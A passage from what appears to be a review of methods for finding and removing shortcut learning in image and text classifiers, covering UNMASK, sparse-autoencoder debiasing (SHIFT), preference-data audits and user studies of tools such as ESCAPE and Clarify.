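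| Concept | ICON rank | Probe rank | Change in error on shifted test set (years) | Conditional independence, largest P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 1 | – | Not possible | Below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 2 | 3 | +0.010 | Below 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 3 | – | −0.031 | Below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 4 | – | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Blood pressure | 5 | 5 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
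| Household income | – | 4 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | – | 2 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | – | 1 | Not possible | 0.15 |

None of the shifted test sets changed the error significantly, and the largest change was equivalent to about 25 days. The conditional independence test detected a dependence for three concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest. The three concepts that only the probes ranked highly (employment status, sex and income) passed neither test. The researchers tested employment status only for conditional independence, because they couldn't construct a shifted test set for it.

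This is good evidence that the probes were mostly picking up correlations with age. Employment status, for example, is an obvious clue to whether someone has reached retirement age. But some results were close to the threshold for passing. After correction for eight tests, a P value had to be below 0.00625 in all five repetitions. Blood pressure just missed this with 0.0065, and income wasn't far off.

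A dependence that remains after accounting for age isn't necessarily a shortcut either. If heavy drinking ages the brain, a network that detects brain ageing should estimate higher ages for heavy drinkers than for other people of the same age. A dependence on the scan date is more suspicious, since the date has no obvious connection to the brain.

### How many shortcuts do audits miss?

These audits can check the cues they find, but none of them can say how many they missed. The miss rate would be

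miss rate = missed shortcuts ÷ (found shortcuts + missed shortcuts)

and nobody knows the number of missed shortcuts in a model trained on natural data. Hosseini and colleagues say openly that SpurLens aims to find strong cues reliably, not to find all of them. SpuriVerse can't supply the rate either. Its 124 cues correspond to about 1 percent of GPT-4o's errors, but GPT-4o did the first screening, so any cue it failed to recognise in its own mistakes never reached a human reviewer.

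Comparing searches shows that misses are common. Neuhaus and colleagues discuss an earlier search of ImageNet that used looser criteria and reported 630 spurious features, almost twice their own 322. It still missed the feeders, the graffiti, and the plants that made classifiers answer "koala". In SpurLens, 43 percent of the cues that Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed for COCO objects had a near-equivalent on GPT-4's list. Hosseini and colleagues find this overlap reassuring because it suggests that the results don't depend much on which model proposes the cues. But the other 57 percent had no near-equivalent, so using a second model would add many candidates.

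The overlap between two searches could give a rough estimate of the total number of shortcuts, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice. If one search confirms 60 shortcuts, another confirms 50, and 20 are found by both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150, of which the two searches together have found 90. This assumes that finding a shortcut in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. In practice, both searches would tend to find cues that are large, common and easy to name, which would make the overlap too big and the estimated total too small.

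## Audits of text classifiers and language models

An auditor can outline the grass in a photograph, but many concepts in text have no specific location. A sarcastic tone belongs to a whole passage, and a classifier that compares two sentences can rely on how many words they share. A concept can also be worded in many ways. "Nobody came" and "attendance was zero" share no words, so searching for "nobody" would miss some cases, and deleting the word might not remove the idea. Simple associations are easy to count, however, because a program can check exactly whether a text contains a given word or exceeds a given length.

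### How UNMASK searches for shortcuts

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built an automated audit around such checks. Their main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (*entailment*), contradicts it, or does neither (*neutral*). They audited classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, in five steps:

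1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposes superficial patterns. For each pattern it also writes a line of code that detects it.
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the pipeline merges near-duplicates. On MNLI this reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. The pipeline looks for patterns that go with a label in 70 percent of the examples, then repeats the test on the other 30 percent. It keeps the ten best.
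4. It checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on examples where that label is wrong.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The pipeline then measures how far the probability of the associated label falls.

Only the last two steps involve the classifier. A pattern counts as a shortcut only if removing it lowers the probability by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a P value below 0.01.

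The strength of the association in the data is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the label with the pattern) ÷ (odds of the label without it)

A high odds ratio can make a weak clue seem strong. Sentence pairs that share more than two words have an odds ratio of 3.49 for entailment, but only 39 percent of them are entailments, compared with 33 percent of all pairs in the balanced sample. Sharing two words or fewer is more informative, since the same figures imply that only about 15 percent of those pairs are entailments.

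### Which patterns did BERT and RoBERTa use?

Ravuru and Srivastava trained each model three times and got the same verdicts each time. The changes below appear to be those for BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
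| High overall word overlap | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence much longer | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
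| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The seventh row shows most clearly why an auditor needs to test the model as well as the data. Both models learned from the same examples, but removing the pattern affected BERT and had almost no effect on RoBERTa. Step 4 would not have revealed this, because all ten patterns passed it for both models.

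The paper also uses the last row to argue that a strong association doesn't guarantee reliance. That is true in general, but this row is poor evidence for it. The pattern's average change was larger than that of two patterns that passed, and it failed because only 27 usable pairs remained. The paper estimates that the test had a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so "not established" would be a fairer verdict than "no".

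The nine confirmed patterns represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, since three measure word overlap, five involve negation or words such as "never", and one measures length. When several patterns occurred in the same example, GPT-4o tried to remove them together, so the change credited to one could come from another. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the changes are upper bounds on each pattern's own contribution.

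Their example of an edit also shows how hard it is to remove a concept from text. In the original sentence, Nepalese temples could not take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The edit passed the code's check because the list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot", but the sentence is as negative as before. The experiment therefore measures reliance on particular negative words, and reliance on negation itself could be greater.

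An edit can also change the correct label. A human reviewer found that the correct label had arguably shifted towards "neutral" in 5 of 50 edited MNLI pairs. If the label really had changed in a tenth of the pairs, even a perfect classifier could show an average drop of up to 10 points, which is larger than several of the effects in the table. But some of the edits that affected BERT barely affected RoBERTa, so label changes are unlikely to explain all of the effects.

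### Insults and film reviews

Ravuru and Srivastava also audited classifiers of toxic comments on the CivilComments dataset. All ten patterns passed for both models, and removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. Six of the patterns mentioned groups of people, such as Muslims or black people. Together, these six covered all of the eight identities that human annotators had labelled except "male" and "female".

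Derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern. The models clearly rely on these words, but calling someone an idiot is a large part of what makes a comment toxic. In UNMASK, no human decides whether a pattern is relevant to the task. UNMASK instructs GPT-4o to propose only irrelevant patterns and filters out those that appear in nearly all examples of a label, but neither step excluded the derogatory terms.

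The audit found no shortcuts on film reviews. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" had average odds ratios of about 5, but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test had a significant effect on BERT. The paper concludes that the model had learned to ignore these associations. I don't think that follows, because the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment. A model could rely on "terrible" in the original and "a waste of two hours" in the edited version, and give the same answer. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those exact words, but it may still use them.

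The patterns were still useful for repair. Kirichenko and colleagues had shown that retraining only a network's last layer on balanced groups could reduce its reliance on shortcuts, but their method needed people to label the groups. UNMASK formed the groups from its own patterns and raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, about the same as the 70.1 percent reported with human labels. A different repair method raised accuracy from 52.4 to 65.0 percent on HANS, a test of sentence pairs in which word overlap is often misleading.

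A simpler search for single words returned only insults in its top ten, and none of the eight identities. Retraining the last layer with its groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8 percent. But the simple search did better than UNMASK (69.3 against 66.0 percent) with the repair method that combines the model with a deliberately biased one. Finding more of the relevant concepts therefore didn't always lead to a better repair.

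UNMASK also can't find anything that doesn't fit in a line of code, including topic and style.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Sparse autoencoders can avoid this limit, because a feature can respond to many wordings of one idea. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used them to find and remove a planted shortcut in a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

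The classifier was a linear one trained on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. To find the features behind its answers, the researchers estimated what would happen to its error on the training data if each feature were zero:

effect of a feature = (error with the feature at zero) − (original error)

Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated these effects from gradients. They found 67 features with a substantial effect and examined each one using the passages and words that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They then ablated the 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. They called this method SHIFT.

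The table also includes results from a later reply to the experiment, discussed below. "Gender accuracy" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender under the training pattern, so 50 percent is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features ablated after human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
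| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features ablated using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons ablated using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Reply: only 10 word-level features ablated | 85.6 | – | 72.3 |
| Reply: gendered words deleted from the data | 93.7 | – | 89.2 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Since the test groups were equal in size, the two accuracies in the first row imply that the original classifier correctly classified about 99 percent of male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses. After ablation, the figures were 92.5 and 84.5 percent. Retraining helped further even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data, which suggests little usable information about gender remained.

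A later version of the experiment used Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. The researchers judged 43 of its 46 features irrelevant, and removing them raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2 to only 50.0 percent. Retraining then raised it to 92.9 percent. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect on either model, so the effect depended on which features were removed.

On Pythia, selecting features by human judgement worked at least as well as selecting them with gender labels. On Gemma it worked somewhat worse, with a worst-group accuracy of 50.0 percent before retraining, against 56.7 percent with labels. In both cases the judges were the researchers who had planted the shortcut. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise features for a shortcut they already suspect, but not that they would have discovered the gender shortcut by themselves.

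### Was the profession test too easy?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that the Bias in Bios dataset is too simple to show the value of sparse autoencoders. Ten features from the layer that represents individual words accounted for most of SHIFT's improvement. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training data and then training a classifier on an early layer worked about as well as SHIFT with retraining.

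I find this persuasive, because an auditor who suspects gender can delete "she" and "he" in a few minutes, without training an autoencoder. The reply's author acknowledges that it doesn't show SHIFT is a bad method. A better test would use a concept that no list of words can capture, such as flattery in a correct answer.

Later work still uses the dataset. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy similar to SHIFT's on three language models, with fewer features and less computing time. This is a useful gain in efficiency, but it doesn't address the objection.

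In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) studied stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B by ablating features, which they chose either by estimated effect on the output or by correlation with the demographic concept. Choosing by effect worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise which groups names belonged to. Choosing by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education. Estimates of effect can evidently miss useful features, although correlation doesn't establish that the model relies on a feature.

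### Associations in training and preference data

Sparse autoencoders can also search a text collection before anyone trains a model on it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran documents through a language model and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features were active in each. They then looked for pairs of features that occurred together unusually often, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

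NPMI = log[P(both) ÷ (P(first) × P(second))] ÷ −log P(both)

The score is 1 if two features always occur together and 0 if they are independent. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had different meanings.

The method was tested on a set of 1,000 documents containing planted associations. Ten of the documents were artificial, including explanations of baseball rules in slang and Croatian text full of emojis. The method recovered the planted associations. A language model that read the same documents found the associations only some of the time, depending on the order in which it read them.

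This is a clear test, but NPMI gives higher scores to pairs in which both concepts are rare. If all ten Croatian documents in a collection of 1,000 contain emojis and so do 40 others, the score is 0.65. With 90 others instead of 40, the score falls to 0.50, below the 0.6 threshold that Jiang and colleagues used on real data, although every Croatian document still contains emojis.

The method revealed that offensive language in CivilComments co-occurred with mentions of race, gender and religion. UNMASK's edits show that classifiers trained on this collection rely on some of the same associations. In the training data for the language model Tulu-3, Jiang and colleagues found that maths questions in a particular format co-occurred with the phrase "I hope it is correct". They confirmed that the model had learned to produce the phrase in response to that format.

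Preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers, are especially important because developers use them to train *reward models*, which guide the training of language models. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to explain such choices and found that users of LMArena, a site where people compare models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. When they relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37 percent with no loss of general performance. This is stronger evidence than the association alone because it shows that the labels affected the trained model.

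UNMASK found the opposite association in the safety questions of RewardBench2, a test for reward models. Apologetic language there had an odds ratio of 25.5 for the *preferred* answer. Refusing may well be correct on those questions, so the association may not be spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the data steps, without a reward model, so the result doesn't show whether a reward model would rely on the association.

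Matched answers would test reliance more directly. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method that generates pairs of answers in different formats, finds the features that respond to the format, and suppresses them in the reward model. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead looks for a suspect direction in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, so nobody has to name the concept first. It then blocks the model from learning the spurious link, with the aim of preventing reliance on the concept while keeping it decodable from the activations.

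### Visual displays for text

Jiang and colleagues plot each pair of features by its NPMI and by how similar the two labels are. Surprising associations appear where NPMI is high and similarity is low. Like ESCAPE's plot, it helps a user choose what to inspect, but it is based only on the documents, so it can't show whether a classifier uses an association. Marks and colleagues draw circuits as graphs, with squares for groups of features and triangles for the parts of the activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. The triangles are useful because they show that some of the computation remains unexplained.

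For individual features, they use a page that lists the words with the strongest activations and shows example passages with the active words shaded blue. In a user test of this display, people rated the features from the profession classifier 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for its neurons. The raters came from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they were asked to describe and rate features, not to find shortcuts. The scatter plot and the circuit graphs don't seem to have had a comparable test.

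The raters also tended to describe a feature by its topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns, a consistent mistake that matters for naming concepts.

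## What user studies show

To find a shortcut with any of these displays, someone has to notice a pattern, suspect that the network relies on it, and recognise that it is irrelevant to the task. Only a few experiments have tested whether people can do this, and their results depend heavily on which images participants saw and what the researchers told them beforehand.

### ESCAPE compared with a list of images

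Ahn and colleagues recruited 22 people with experience in machine learning or statistics, 13 of them at doctoral level. Half used ESCAPE, and the other half used a simpler system with a confusion matrix and a list of images showing each one's true class, predicted class and confidence. Everyone had an hour, including a 15-minute introduction, to examine a cat and dog classifier. The researchers had trained it on the skewed photographs, so they knew which associations they had strengthened.

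For the main task, participants had to discover associations between concepts and classes, without any predefined concepts to help them.

| Planted association | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the simpler system |
|---|---|---|
| Cage with cats | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass with dogs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person with dogs | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink objects with cats | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
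| Jeans or sky blue with dogs | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Total | 22 of 55 | 8 of 55 |

ESCAPE users found an average of 2.0 of the five associations, compared with 0.7 for the other group. With groups this small, only the differences for "cage" and "grass" are hard to explain by chance (Fisher's exact test, P ≈ 0.03 and 0.02). For "person", P ≈ 0.67, so the study provides little evidence that ESCAPE helped users find that association. Almost nobody in either group found the last two associations, which were also the weakest in the data.

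Participants often relied on common sense. One reasoned that cats live indoors, so they are likely to be pictured in a cage or with household objects. But guessing is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because users of the simpler system could guess too, and only one of them named grass.

Ahn and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the concepts people named were correct (a precision of 0.75), but that people found only about two-fifths of the concepts they could have found (a recall of 0.39). The recall seems to cover only ESCAPE users, since their total in the table is 40 percent and the total for both groups is 27 percent. The precision may be slightly too low if some of the "wrong" answers were real associations that nobody had planted.

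### Which parts of ESCAPE helped?

The concept association plot probably contributed less to these discoveries than other parts of the system. It shows a concept only after someone has defined it, and participants started this task with none defined. They mostly formed their hypotheses using the map of images and the panels that compare correct and incorrect predictions. Five participants liked the plot best, saying it helped them make sense of two kinds of association they normally couldn't measure. This suggests the plot is more useful for checking hypotheses than for forming them.

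A later task tested the plot more directly by asking participants to rank seven predefined concepts by their association with a class and by their influence on misclassified cats. Ahn and colleagues report that ESCAPE users did better, but give no figures. Even with figures, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because ESCAPE displays both quantities and the simpler system displays neither. A good ranking would show that people can read the plot, but not that the plot represents the network accurately.

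The diagnosis task has a milder version of this problem. All 11 ESCAPE users correctly judged the extent of the misclassifications, both for individual images and for whole classes. Only five users of the simpler system did so for images, and only one did for classes. ESCAPE has a chart that summarises confident errors, whereas the other group had to work them out from the list.

The simpler system was also a weak baseline. Ahn and colleagues chose it because they couldn't run the interactive tools from related research, and they note that practitioners commonly debug with something similar. The study is therefore evidence that ESCAPE improves on ordinary practice, but it doesn't show whether ESCAPE is better than the other displays covered earlier.

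### When nobody mentions the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger study, with 200 participants, to test what happens when people don't know there is a shortcut to find. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. Participants examined a network that classified dog breeds, which was either normal or relied on a planted shortcut, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

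The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals. Participants saw a heatmap, TCAV scores, a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or, in the control condition, only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Not told: normal network | Not told: network with shortcut | Told: normal network | Told: network with shortcut |
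|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and knew about the possible signals rejected the faulty network; their median rating was 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who didn't know what to look for.

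That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Without being told anything, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the faulty network one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations may have made some people uneasy, which could be useful if it led them to investigate. But a median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and the ratings don't show whether anyone noticed the shortcut.

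The success of TCAV also looks smaller when compared with the normal network. Informed users rated the faulty network one point lower than the normal one with TCAV, and also with heatmaps. The TCAV group fell below the midpoint partly because they were more sceptical of both networks. (Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so differences of a point could hide quite different distributions.)

The list of training images did worst. People who saw it gave every network a median rating of 3, whether or not the network had a shortcut and whether or not they knew about the signals.

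### Why the two studies differ

One likely reason is that ESCAPE's users saw the shortcut causing mistakes. The test photographs included cats on grass that the network had classified as dogs, and the map placed them near real dogs on grass. Adebayo and colleagues explain that heatmaps and influential training images depend on this kind of example. To discover that a network relies on a hospital tag, a practitioner has to examine an image with the tag and notice that the tag matters, so someone who looks only at images without the tag may never see a sign of the problem. With TCAV, as the X-ray experiments showed, someone has to name the tag first.

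The studies also gave participants different tasks. Ahn and colleagues asked people to find associations between concepts and classes, which implies that some exist. The uninformed participants in the other study only had to decide whether to recommend a network. ESCAPE's users fell between that study's two groups, since they knew what kind of problem to look for but not which concepts were involved.

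ESCAPE's participants also had more relevant training. They all examined a network with planted shortcuts, so the experiment can't show how often they would have reported shortcuts in a normal one. A useful follow-up would give ESCAPE to people who must decide whether to deploy a network, and would include both normal and faulty networks.

### Clarify: describing mistakes in words

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people without machine-learning expertise could describe a network's mistakes well enough to correct them. Its interface shows images from one class, with correctly classified ones on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."

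For example, suppose a network recognises blue squares but calls red squares ovals. The user compares the two sides and types "red". CLIP then scores how well each image fits the word, and a threshold divides the images into those that match and those that don't. The user sees this division along with an *error score*:

error score = 2 × (balanced accuracy − 0.5)

Balanced accuracy measures how well the phrase separates mistakes from correct predictions. If 80 percent of the misclassified squares match "red" and 70 percent of the correctly classified ones don't, the balanced accuracy is 0.75 and the error score is 0.5. The error score ranges from 0 for a useless phrase to 1 for a perfect one. Users can try as many phrases as they like.

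The system then uses CLIP to divide the training images of that class in the same way, and retrains the network's last layer to reduce the larger of two losses:

loss = max(average loss on matching images, average loss on the others)

A network that does well on blue squares and badly on red ones has a high loss by this measure, so it has to improve on the red ones. Nobody needs to label the colour of each training image.

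Lee and colleagues recruited 26 native English speakers online, all with some programming experience. The participants worked on Waterbirds and CelebA and took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. The table compares the retrained networks with several alternatives, with results in percent.

| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
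|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Standard, with classes balanced | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Group DRO, with groups labelled on every image | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

On CelebA, the average participant came close to Group DRO, which needs far more labelling. The improvement on Waterbirds was smaller, varied between participants (with a standard deviation of 9.0 points), and came with a large drop in average accuracy. If the results were normally distributed, about a quarter of participants would have achieved a lower worst-group accuracy than standard training.

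These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they are based on whichever of each participant's phrases gave the highest worst-group accuracy. Someone correcting a network without group labels couldn't identify that phrase and would have to rely on the error score instead.

### Did the participants find the shortcut?

The phrases are more informative about this than the accuracies. On Waterbirds, 19 of the 26 best phrases described the background (for example, "forest", "greenery" or "no water"), so most participants had noticed something relevant. A few instead wrote phrases such as "beak" or "seagulls".

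On CelebA, where the known shortcut is gender, only 7 of the 26 phrases that improved the network most mentioned men or women. The others included "curly hair", "glasses", "pink" and "white backgrounds". More people had noticed gender than this suggests, since "men" was the most common of the phrases with the highest error scores.

The gain from retraining may come from giving more weight to blond people in general, who make up only 15 percent of the CelebA training images. Balancing the classes without any phrase raised worst-group accuracy from 31.1 to 65.8 percent. Some phrases may also have separated men from women indirectly, as "short hair" probably does. Retraining with random words would show how much of the gain depends on what people write.

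Participants noticed that the network often misclassified people with "dirty blonde" or bleached hair, which the researchers hadn't expected. These errors may not come from a shortcut, however, since human labellers could disagree about whether dark blond hair counts as blond.

The error score encourages trial and error. One participant described chaining several criteria together to get a higher score. Lee and colleagues also report that some people gave vague answers, such as that the model was wrong, or found only very obvious objects.

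A newer study, *From Attribution to Action* (2026), shows even more clearly that people can fix a model's mistake without understanding it. Participants corrected a model by *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening parts of its internal activity and watching how the prediction changes. One task involved a typographic attack, in which writing in an image misleads the model, and the other involved gender bias. Everyone corrected both mistakes, but one participant fixed the typographic one after four attempts without identifying the problem or the component responsible. The paper acknowledges that because everyone succeeded, the results cannot show which tools work better.

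### Hard cases in ImageNet

Lee and colleagues also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, where no spurious associations had been deliberately planted. They focused on 100 classes, using keywords from automatic captions as suggestions, and found 31 phrases that described consistent mistakes. Retraining raised accuracy on the difficult images these phrases described from 21.1 to 28.7 percent, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

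With only 50 validation images per class, some phrases could have matched the mistakes by chance. But the network also did worse on the same kinds of images in ImageNet-V2, a separate collection, so chance can't explain the overall pattern.

Some of the 31 are not shortcuts in the usual sense. The network recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed them on cars, which looks more like a missing association than a misleading one. Other phrases named ordinary varieties of the class, such as "tea cup" for "cup" and "black minivan" for "minivan".

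The researchers compared their phrases with keywords from Bias-to-Text, an automatic method that extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images. Bias-to-Text's top ten keywords included the researchers' phrase for only 5 of the 31 classes. Retraining with its top keywords didn't help, as accuracy on the difficult images went from 45.2 to 44.3 percent. However, the comparison favours Clarify because it covers only classes where Clarify had already found a problem, and leaves out any where only Bias-to-Text found one.

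### Shortcuts behind correct answers

ESCAPE and Clarify both direct people to misclassified images. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a shortcut produces correct answers instead. They asked 18 machine-learning practitioners to inspect a classifier of ten bird species and decide whether it was ready for use.

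The researchers planted two kinds of shortcut. All the training images of Gila woodpeckers contained a cactus, but some test images didn't, so relying on the cactus caused visible mistakes. Hooded mergansers appeared with water in both the training and test images, so relying on water gave the right answer.

Participants could use heatmaps, lists of the concepts that the classifier appeared to use, and a search tool. They identified 3.5 problems on average, and up to 7. But they mostly investigated mistakes in the confusion matrix, and didn't think of problems behind correct predictions unless the researchers prompted them. Some found such a problem by accident while comparing heatmaps for a misclassified bird with those for correctly classified ones.

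The average counts a problem with a suitable correction as one point and a problem without one as half a point, and the researchers discussed four specific failures with participants after they had explored freely, so it is not a success rate for unaided users. The study also had no comparison group without explanations. It is better evidence about how people search than about how much the explanations help.

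Balayn and colleagues describe several ways in which participants went wrong:

- Some assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified image must be a relevant feature. They then dismissed other features in misclassified images as irrelevant, which wasn't always true.
- Some formed a theory from a handful of images and didn't check it against others.
- One decided that the classifier was biased towards colour for most species, looked for images that fitted this idea, and didn't examine which colours and species were involved or search for other problems.

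Lists of concepts helped with some of these difficulties. A participant who saw "water" or "cactus" near the top of a list could suspect a shortcut without starting from an error. Heatmaps were better for rare problems, such as a single goldfinch that the classifier mistook for a grosbeak because the photograph's brightness made it look red. Most participants used both, often getting an idea from one and checking it with the other.

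Participants who had worked with image models generally found more problems, and some participants without this experience didn't know where to begin. But three very experienced participants found fewer than two problems, because they didn't want to search for them by looking at the model's features. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of their plots.

### Do people mind an irrelevant background?

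Seeing a repeated background helps only if the viewer recognises it as a problem. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested this with 59 people and a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway was in danger. For each decision, participants saw five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

The researchers varied which features the five images shared with the original. Five images with the same background implied that the AI was using the background, while varied backgrounds implied that it was ignoring them. An instruction video had explained this type of display and warned that images can be too similar, which raises doubts about whether the AI will cope with new situations.

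| Feature | Average rating when the same | Average rating when varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants sensibly preferred an AI that used the three relevant features. They should also have preferred varied backgrounds, but their ratings slightly favoured the same background, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most people had little preference either way, rather than strong opposite preferences that cancelled out. The two ratings differed by less than 5 points for 40 of the 59 participants, while 14 preferred the same background and only 5 preferred varied ones.

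In some cases a repeated background even improved the ratings. When the person's distance from the tracks varied between images, participants preferred the background to stay the same. They may have taken any similarity as a sign that the AI understood the scene.

This result is worrying for displays that explain a concept with example images, including ESCAPE's detail panel. If every image for "dog" shows a lawn, a viewer may see that as evidence of a good match. But the participants were rating performance rather than looking for shortcuts, and the decisions did not come from a real network. All the photographs also came from one railway testing facility, so the backgrounds may have seemed too alike to matter.

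Instructions could make a large difference to the results of a user study. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked irrelevant concepts in image classifiers that base their predictions on recognisable concepts. The instructions explained shortcut learning, used wolves and snow as an example, and asked people to find and remove spurious concepts. For one of the classifiers, the researchers had also added potentially spurious concepts to the list. This is a reasonable way to collect corrections, but it tests whether people can recognise a bad concept when asked, not whether they would suspect one unprompted.

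### Associations that reverse within groups

People can also misread an association that is clearly visible. *VISPUR* describes a job-training programme that looked harmful because its participants earned less than non-participants. But when Black and non-Black people were considered separately, participants earned more than non-participants in each group. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association reverses when the data are divided into groups.

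Invented figures show how this can happen:

| Group | People in the programme | Their average earnings | People outside it | Their average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80 | $10,000 | 20 | $9,000 |
| Non-Black | 20 | $20,000 | 80 | $19,000 |
| Everyone | 100 | $12,000 | 100 | $17,000 |

In each group, participants earn $1,000 more. Overall they earn $5,000 less, because most of them come from the group with lower earnings.

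A similar mistake is possible with images. If animals on grass tend to be smaller in the frame, someone who sees only the overall figures might blame the grass for errors caused by the animals' small size.

The VISPUR system suggests variables that could distort an association, compares subgroups, and shows step by step how their results combine into the overall one. Its designers first interviewed three practitioners and found that they needed help with these tasks. One had found that students who engaged more with a teaching system did worse on tests, and couldn't tell whether to believe the result. Others chose control variables more or less arbitrarily.

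The designers report that, in a controlled experiment, VISPUR helped people identify the distorting variables and understand why the overall association was misleading.

However, VISPUR works with tables of data and assumes that the table includes every variable that distorts the association. To use it on photographs, someone would first have to think of the animal's size and record it for each image.

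## Choosing which concepts to act on, and what removal achieves

The decision to remove a suspicious concept depends on whether it is legitimate for the task, whether the network relies on it, which misclassifications that reliance causes, and what harm removing it would do.

Judging whether a concept is legitimate takes knowledge of the field, and some cases are hard even for experts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artefacts unrelated to the diagnosis, such as a scanner's watermark, from those that have a medical meaning but don't affect the disease, such as a dermatologist's ink mark beside a mole. The ink mark may predict melanoma well, but only because a dermatologist already found the mole suspicious.

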